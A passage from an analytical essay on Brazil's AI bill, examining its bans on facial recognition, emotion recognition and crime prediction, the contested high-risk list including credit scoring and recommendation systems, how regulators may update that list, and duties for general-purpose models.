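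The redraft also appears to keep the Senate's paragraph requiring biometric identification to be proportionate and strictly necessary. This requirement makes sense in a law that allows some uses, but not in one that bans them all. A police force could cite the paragraph as evidence that Congress expected some use to continue.

### Emotion recognition and crime prediction

The Coalition wants to move emotion recognition from the high-risk list to the banned one. It argues that facial features cannot reveal what people feel, since expressions vary between individuals and cultures. Azevedo and colleagues support this with a 2019 review by the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett and others. If the technology does not work, it has little benefit to weigh against its harms, such as a guard stopping someone because a camera labelled them angry. The argument is weaker against systems that also use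 voice or other information, and the case against those would need separate evidence.

The Coalition's proposed ban on emotion recognition covers public and "semi-open" places, with an exception for supervised therapy with the patient's consent. But the Coalition would also remove emotion recognition from the high-risk list. An app that reads a user's emotions at home could then be on neither list and face lighter duties than under the Senate text, unless another high-risk category covered it.

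The Senate's banned list already includes crime prediction by profiling. Yet the high-risk list includes systems that administrative authorities use to predict offences from profiles of individuals, which implies that they are allowed. The Coalition would remove this contradiction by deleting the high-risk entry. As evidence of racial bias, it cites an investigation by the American news organisation ProPublica into COMPAS, a program that estimates whether defendants will reoffend. Azevedo and colleagues add that the law should punish people for what they do, not for who they are, an objection that would apply even to an unbiased program.

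The 2023 bill had the same conflict. It listed individual crime-risk assessments as high-risk. Bioni and colleagues thought the bill would prohibit predictive policing because it limited biometric identification to individual prosecutions, but a program can predict crime from police records without using cameras.

The Coalition is less strict about software that searches large datasets for patterns of crime. Azevedo and colleagues wanted to ban it in 2023, and Nunes criticised its high-risk status in 2024. In its 2025 paper, the Coalition would keep the software classified as high-risk, require anonymous data where possible, and prohibit discrimination. Removing names would protect individuals, but it would not stop a program from repeatedly sending police to the same poor district.

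### "With the purpose of"

The first four bans on the Senate's list apply to systems "with the purpose of" doing the harmful thing. The Coalition wants to delete these words because a developer's intention is hard to prove. It says the current wording permits tools that generate child abuse material as long as nobody created them for that purpose.

An image generator built for illustrators might also be capable of producing child abuse images because of its training data and design. The ban probably does not cover this product, because the company did not build it for that purpose, but it does cover a user who sets out to make such images. Another paragraph of article 13 also requires developers to take measures against the banned uses of their systems, so the Coalition's claim is too simple. However, breaking that duty is different from selling a banned product, and the article does not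 say how strong the measures must be.

The redraft has the opposite problem because it bans systems that "enable" the production of such material or "facilitate" its creation, whatever their purpose. A determined user might get past the safeguards of almost any powerful image generator, so the ban could cover the whole category if read strictly, including products from companies that had taken every reasonable precaution. The Coalition seems to have seen a similar danger in the ban on manipulation, where it removes the purpose requirement but limits the ban to "subliminal techniques". The ban on abuse material needs a limit too. It could cover only systems built to produce such material and those released without effective safeguards when the developer could have foreseen the misuse.

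### Peck's objection to fixed bans

Peck argued in her July 2024 slides that banned systems are hard to list because so much depends on how and where people use them. She also found the wording of the June 2024 text too broad, as it referred to behaviour that "causes or is likely to cause" harm to health, safety or other fundamental rights.

Article 13 mostly bans uses, and its entries already include some context, which answers the first point. The rule on biometric identification, for example, depends on distance, timing and place, so it does not affect a person who unlocks a phone with their face. The Senate partly answered the second point by dropping "is likely to cause". That made the ban more certain but narrower, since an authority may now have to show actual harm before acting. The phrase "other fundamental rights" is still open-ended. A betting app that learns when a user is most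 likely to gamble again might exploit a vulnerability and harm the user's health, but its developer could reasonably be unsure whether the ban applies.

Peck was right about private uses of facial recognition, because the general ban covers shops, banks, schools and stadiums that are open to the public, but the exceptions concern only policing and the courts. She suggested either making the list less detailed or expressly allowing AI video surveillance for purposes such as security and the protection of children and elderly people. A less detailed list would worsen the vagueness she complains about. An express rule for private places would be clearer, whether Congress allowed these uses or banned them.

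## Which uses should count as high-risk

For most companies, the high-risk list matters more than the bans because it covers ordinary products such as hiring software and diagnostic tools. Pacheco (2023), in *Projeto de Lei n° 2338, de 2023*, listed fourteen high-risk uses. Zanatta and Rielli (2024), in *The Artificial Intelligence Legislation in Brazil*, describe twelve in the text that the Senate committee approved on 5 December 2024, five days before the full Senate passed the bill. The table groups some related entries.

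| Area | 2023 bill | December 2024 text |
|---|---|---|
| Critical infrastructure | Safety devices for traffic, water and power | Only where the AI is decisive and the risk is significant |
| Education | Admission, assessment and monitoring of students | Decisive admissions and assessments; monitoring, unless purely for safety |
| Work | Hiring, promotion, dismissal, task allocation, performance | Same, without task allocation |
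| Essential services and benefits | Access and eligibility | Same |
| Credit | Borrowing capacity and credit ratings | Not listed |
| Emergency calls | Dispatch and priorities | Assessing calls and setting priorities |
| Courts | Administration of justice generally | Help with facts and law where liberties are at risk; no administrative tools |
| Autonomous vehicles | Where they may endanger people | In public spaces, where the danger is significant |
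| Health | Health applications generally | Help with diagnosis and procedures, where the risk is significant |
| Biometrics | Identification systems | Emotion recognition |
| Policing and investigations | Individual risk assessment, crime data analysis, evidence and profiling | Crime data analysis, evidence and profiling |
| Borders | Migration and border control | Assessing who may enter the country |

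The December text keeps most of the areas on the 2023 list but words them more narrowly. For example, the 2023 list clearly covered an app that assigns deliveries to couriers. Under the December text, the app counts as high-risk only if it also does something else on the list, such as rating the couriers' performance.

The December text also exempts a system that does not influence the decision or that only performs a narrow procedural task. A company can petition the sector regulator for an exemption on these grounds. This largely answers Ana Bialer's July 2024 complaint that companies could ask to leave the high-risk tier but did not know what they had to show.

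### What the label requires

Both the company that develops a high-risk system and the one that deploys it have duties. Gomes's report of 3 December 2024, *Complementação de Voto*, requires deployers to document the system throughout its life, test its reliability, check its results for discrimination and record how far humans supervised it. Developers must test for safety, keep records of how the system operates and give deployers the information they need to meet their own duties. Both must act against discriminatory bias. The impact assessment is a further requirement.

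People affected by a high-risk system gain the right to receive an explanation, contest the result and have a human review it. Public bodies must also log who used the system, on which case and for what purpose, and they must stop using it if the impact assessment finds risks they cannot remove or substantially reduce.

These rules leave a lot of leeway. Companies need only make "reasonable efforts", sector regulators can relax or waive some duties, and human supervision is not required where it would take disproportionate effort. How much the high-risk tier demands of companies will depend largely on the regulators.

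### Keeping the list up to date

Critics of the bill said that a list written into law would soon be out of date. Guedes answered in the testimony that the text included a mechanism for updating the list, so "the law here is dynamic". She also welcomed the list's return. A month before the June 2024 text, Coalizão Direitos na Rede and other groups had asked the committee in a joint submission (2024) to bring back part of the 2023 version.

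In their 2023 study, Bioni and colleagues favour combining an illustrative list, which a regulator may extend, with criteria written into the law. Companies can see from the list which uses already count as high-risk, and the criteria limit what a regulator can add later. The researchers found the same combination in the Canadian, European and Chilean proposals.

Gomes added an economic argument in December. Under a closed list, a company whose risky product was not listed would escape the duties that its competitors had to meet. If the list included software that screens job applicants but not equally risky software that screens tenants, a company could sell the tenant-screening software without testing it for bias, and regulators could do nothing until Congress changed the law.

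Who can add cases has changed between versions of the bill. The 2023 version let a single authority extend both the high-risk list and the list of bans. The authority had to find that a use met at least one of nine criteria, such as wide scale, effects on a vulnerable group or harm that is hard to reverse. It also had to consult the sector regulator and the public, hold a hearing and analyse the likely impact of the change.

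The December text gives the power to a network of regulators called the SIA, which the data protection authority coordinates. Regulators such as the Central Bank have the main say in their own markets, and the data protection authority covers activities without a regulator. The text now lists eleven criteria, and meeting one is still enough. Public participation and an impact analysis remain compulsory.

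Some criteria have become harder to meet. One 2023 criterion required only that a system could harm people's rights or their use of a service. Its nearest equivalent in the December version requires both "unlawful or abusive" legal effects and worse access to public or essential services. The two articles on updating mention only high-risk uses, so they do not support the Coalition's view that regulators may add to the bans.

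Guedes's reply therefore holds for adding uses to the list. The December text also lets sector regulators specify which uses within the listed areas are not high-risk, which partly addresses Senator Pontes's worry about fixed lists. But a regulator close to its industry could use this power to remove every use from a category without a vote in Congress.

In November 2024, negotiators were trying to weaken the updating mechanism by turning the illustrative list into a closed one, according to an opinion article in Brasil de Fato by Jonas Valente and Helena Martins, two researchers who campaign for communication rights and opposed the change. They said that the federal government, until then a quiet supporter of the bill, had begun to back a weaker text after its economic and industry ministries joined the talks. Zanatta and Rielli also describe pressure to weaken the article on new cases,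 "possibly supported by the federal government". Gomes's draft of 28 November nevertheless kept the list open.

Gomes made a concession to companies that feared unpredictable regulators. He said he was strengthening the regulators' duty to justify and account for their decisions, but the clause he added only guarantees the affected industries a chance to comment. The problem was still unresolved a year later, when Data Privacy Brasil's *Nota técnica Sistema nacional de governança e regulação de IA* (2025) asked how to limit the regulators' discretion for the sake of legal certainty.

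### Credit scoring

Guedes wanted credit scoring back on the high-risk list more than any other use. The 2023 bill listed any system that assesses a person's capacity to take on debt or sets their credit rating. That entry had been removed by May 2024, when the consumer organisation Idec (2024) called its absence a gap in the draft. The June 2024 text restored much of the list but left credit scoring out. Guedes told the senators that restoring it was "indispensable", and its omission was one of her two most urgent criticisms, alongside facial recognition.

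She argued first that people need credit to exercise other rights. A family may need a loan to get a home, and a self-employed driver may need one to buy the car they work in. A wrong refusal can therefore deprive someone of much more than the loan itself. A lender can still reasonably refuse a person who is unlikely to repay, so the argument does not give anyone a right to a particular loan. The Coalition's later paper goes further by referring to a "right to credit", but her argument does not depend on such a right.

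Her second point was that automated scoring can discriminate. A model can do this without any information about race. Suppose two applicants have the same income and the same record of paying their bills, but one lives in a poor district where more people default. If the model uses postcodes, it gives that applicant a lower score because more of their neighbours defaulted. Where Black applicants are more likely to live in poor districts, they will be marked down this way more often.

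Guedes said that research had proved this potential for discrimination, but she named no study. In its 2025 paper, Coalizão Direitos na Rede also refers to studies of credit scoring without citing any. The mechanism is plausible enough to justify asking lenders to test their models. But neither source shows how often Brazilian lenders' models discriminate or by how much, and a legislator would want to know both before deciding how heavy the duties should be.

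She added that scoring models use large amounts of personal data, which is itself a reason for stronger protection. This is her weakest reason for a separate entry, because data protection law applies to credit scoring whatever its risk tier.

Lenders have a reasonable case on the other side. The Central Bank already supervises banks, and the data protection law lets people ask for a review of fully automated decisions about their credit. A good score can also help a borrower without property or contacts whom a bank manager might have turned away. If a human had to review every disputed refusal of a small loan, some small loans might no longer be worth offering.

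Guedes told the senators that the extra cost is close to zero in sectors that already have similar obligations. If that is right, the high-risk duties should cost banks little, but the same reasoning suggests that they would also add less protection there. They would probably matter more for a lightly supervised firm that sells scores or lends through an app.

High-risk status would still let a lender use postcodes, but would require it to test for discriminatory results, document what it found and explain a refusal to the applicant. Without that status, a rejected borrower would still have the bill's general rights to privacy and non-discrimination, but much less information to show that something went wrong.

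Credit scoring was still off the list when the committee voted. According to Zanatta and Rielli, Gomes stressed that day that both Febraban, the banks' federation, and the Coalition supported his text. Febraban's support does not show that the banks asked for credit scoring to be removed. Despite supporting the text, the Coalition asked the deputies in 2025 to put credit scoring back on the list.

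The Chamber could still add credit scoring to the high-risk list. If it does not, regulators could add it later under the criteria on discrimination or vulnerable groups, though for banks the decision would lie mainly with the Central Bank. A lender might also face the argument that credit is an "essential" private service and so is already on the list. That argument is hard to sustain, because the 2023 bill listed essential services and credit separately, and only the credit entry was removed.

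### Recommendation systems

The June 2024 text did list the systems that choose what people see online. According to the Senado Federal transcript, Artur Romeu of Reporters Without Borders read out the entry at the hearing where Guedes spoke. The entry covered the large-scale and mostly automated production, selection, recommendation and distribution of content by internet companies that aim to maximise the time people spend on their services.

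Romeu supported the entry because news organisations depend on these systems. He said that news sites get about two-thirds of their online reach from search engines and social networks, and that the systems often favour advertising revenue and engagement over quality. A newspaper can lose much of its audience without learning why when a platform changes its ranking.

Three senators proposed removing the entry, and Gomes agreed on 3 December. He called it too generic and said its imprecise wording could harm important sectors. He also said the bill must never be used to restrict freedom of expression.

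The first reason has some merit, since streaming services and shops' product feeds also recommend things to keep people watching or browsing. The second is less convincing because the high-risk duties concern testing, records and explanations, and do not require platforms to remove particular posts. There is still an indirect risk that a platform that had to report on dangers to democratic debate might demote lawful but controversial posts to avoid trouble with a regulator.

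Gomes also rejected a narrower amendment, limited to systems that distribute content to children or affect their rights. He replied that the bill already protected minors by banning AI that produces sexual abuse material. But that ban doesn't cover other harms, such as a video feed that shows a thirteen-year-old one extreme diet after another, so the amendment deserved a separate answer.

The Coalition's 2025 proposal is narrower than the June entry because it would cover recommendation systems only where they may pose significant risks to freedom of expression, access to information or other fundamental rights. The Coalition insists that this is not a way to regulate platforms, and cites studies showing that automated tools work poorly in some languages, discriminate and may influence behaviour.

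Part of that argument is about content moderation (finding and removing posts that break the rules), but the proposed entry is about systems designed to hold people's attention. A filter that wrongly deletes posts in an indigenous language is a problem, but the entry might not cover it because the filter's purpose is not to increase engagement. The evidence about influence on behaviour is more relevant to the entry.

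Regulators might be able to return these systems to the high-risk list themselves. The December text's criteria for new cases include possible harm to children, and Gomes at first kept another criterion on the integrity of information, freedom of expression and democracy. Before the committee's vote, however, he gave up a provision that Randolfe Rodrigues, the government's leader in Congress, called rather confusing, Brasil de Fato reported. Marcos Rogério, the opposition leader, had earlier tried to delete the criterion on information integrity, so Gomes may have given it up to reach the agreement.

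### Administrative tools in the courts

The Coalition also objects to the exemption for administrative software in the courts, arguing that even these tools can violate rights in an area as sensitive as access to justice. A program that only sets the order in which a court hears cases may leave a sick person waiting months for a hearing on a benefit claim.

Deleting the exemption would not make every calendar and room-booking program high-risk, because the exception for narrow procedural tasks would still apply. It might not make the case-sorting program high-risk either, because the entry would still cover only systems that help judges investigate facts and apply the law. To achieve its aim, the Coalition would need to expand the entry to cover administrative decisions that affect a person's case.

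### How many systems would be high-risk?

Guedes cited the European Commission's estimate of 5% to 15%. It is a useful rough indication, but the Commission made it for a European proposal with a different list of high-risk uses, which includes credit scoring.

The share of systems that are high-risk is also a poor guide to the share of people they affect. If a country had 1,000 AI systems, 50 to 150 would be high-risk on this estimate. One might screen job applicants for a single shop, while another might decide who receives a national welfare benefit.

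The cost figure of 5% to 10% for newly regulated sectors is similarly limited, because an average can understate the burden on small firms. If the figure is a share of what a system costs to build, it would add R$10,000 to R$20,000 to a program costing R$200,000. But a proper test for discrimination may cost about as much for a cheap program as for an expensive one.

ITS Rio's *100 IA* sorts real uses of AI into the bill's risk tiers, which is a better method. Any such count depends on the sample and on the version of the list. Assessors also have to guess at rules that do not exist yet, because article 14 leaves regulators to define its terms more closely. For example, a tool that gives schools a score for each applicant is high-risk if the score is a "determining factor" in admission, and two careful assessors could disagree about whether it is.

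### General-purpose models

A list organised by use works well for a product with one purpose, but, as Bioni and colleagues noted, it is harder to apply to generative AI. The same language model can write a birthday poem, rank job applicants or advise a patient. Calling the model high-risk because it can rank applicants would burden its use for writing poems, and calling it low-risk would ignore its use for advising patients.

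The December text addresses this with separate duties for the developers of these models. They must carry out a preliminary assessment, now optional for other systems, that considers the uses they can reasonably expect. Before commercial release, developers of generative systems must also identify and reduce foreseeable risks to fundamental rights, the environment and access to information.

Developers of models with "systemic risk" have heavier duties. The text defines this risk as possible harmful effects with a significant impact on fundamental rights. These developers must document their tests and the risks they could not remove, publish a summary of the training data, limit energy use and write instructions that other companies can understand. The definition has no numerical threshold, so a developer cannot easily tell whether its model is included.

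Several senators wanted to limit the duties for general-purpose and generative AI to high-risk systems. Gomes refused, saying these duties already applied only to models with systemic risk. That is true of the heavier duties, but the preliminary assessment and the duty to reduce foreseeable risks apply regardless of systemic risk. A small company with a modest image generator would therefore have to meet both requirements unless regulators exempted it.

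The use-based list still applies to tools built on general models. If a Brazilian firm builds a hiring tool on a language model developed abroad, the tool is high-risk because hiring is on the list. A firm that substantially modifies a system or changes its purpose also takes on the developer's duties. Gomes rejected an attempt to drop the reference to purpose, on the grounds that a new purpose alone can change the level of risk.

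This partly answers Wagner Meira Júnior's question about Brazilian products that depend on platforms such as ChatGPT. The model's developer must cooperate with firms that build on the model for as long as the developer provides the service, so the hiring firm could ask for the information it needs to test its rankings. The developer has to help only "to the extent of its participation", and the bill protects its trade secrets. A small firm may therefore remain responsible for a product even though it cannot inspect the most important part.
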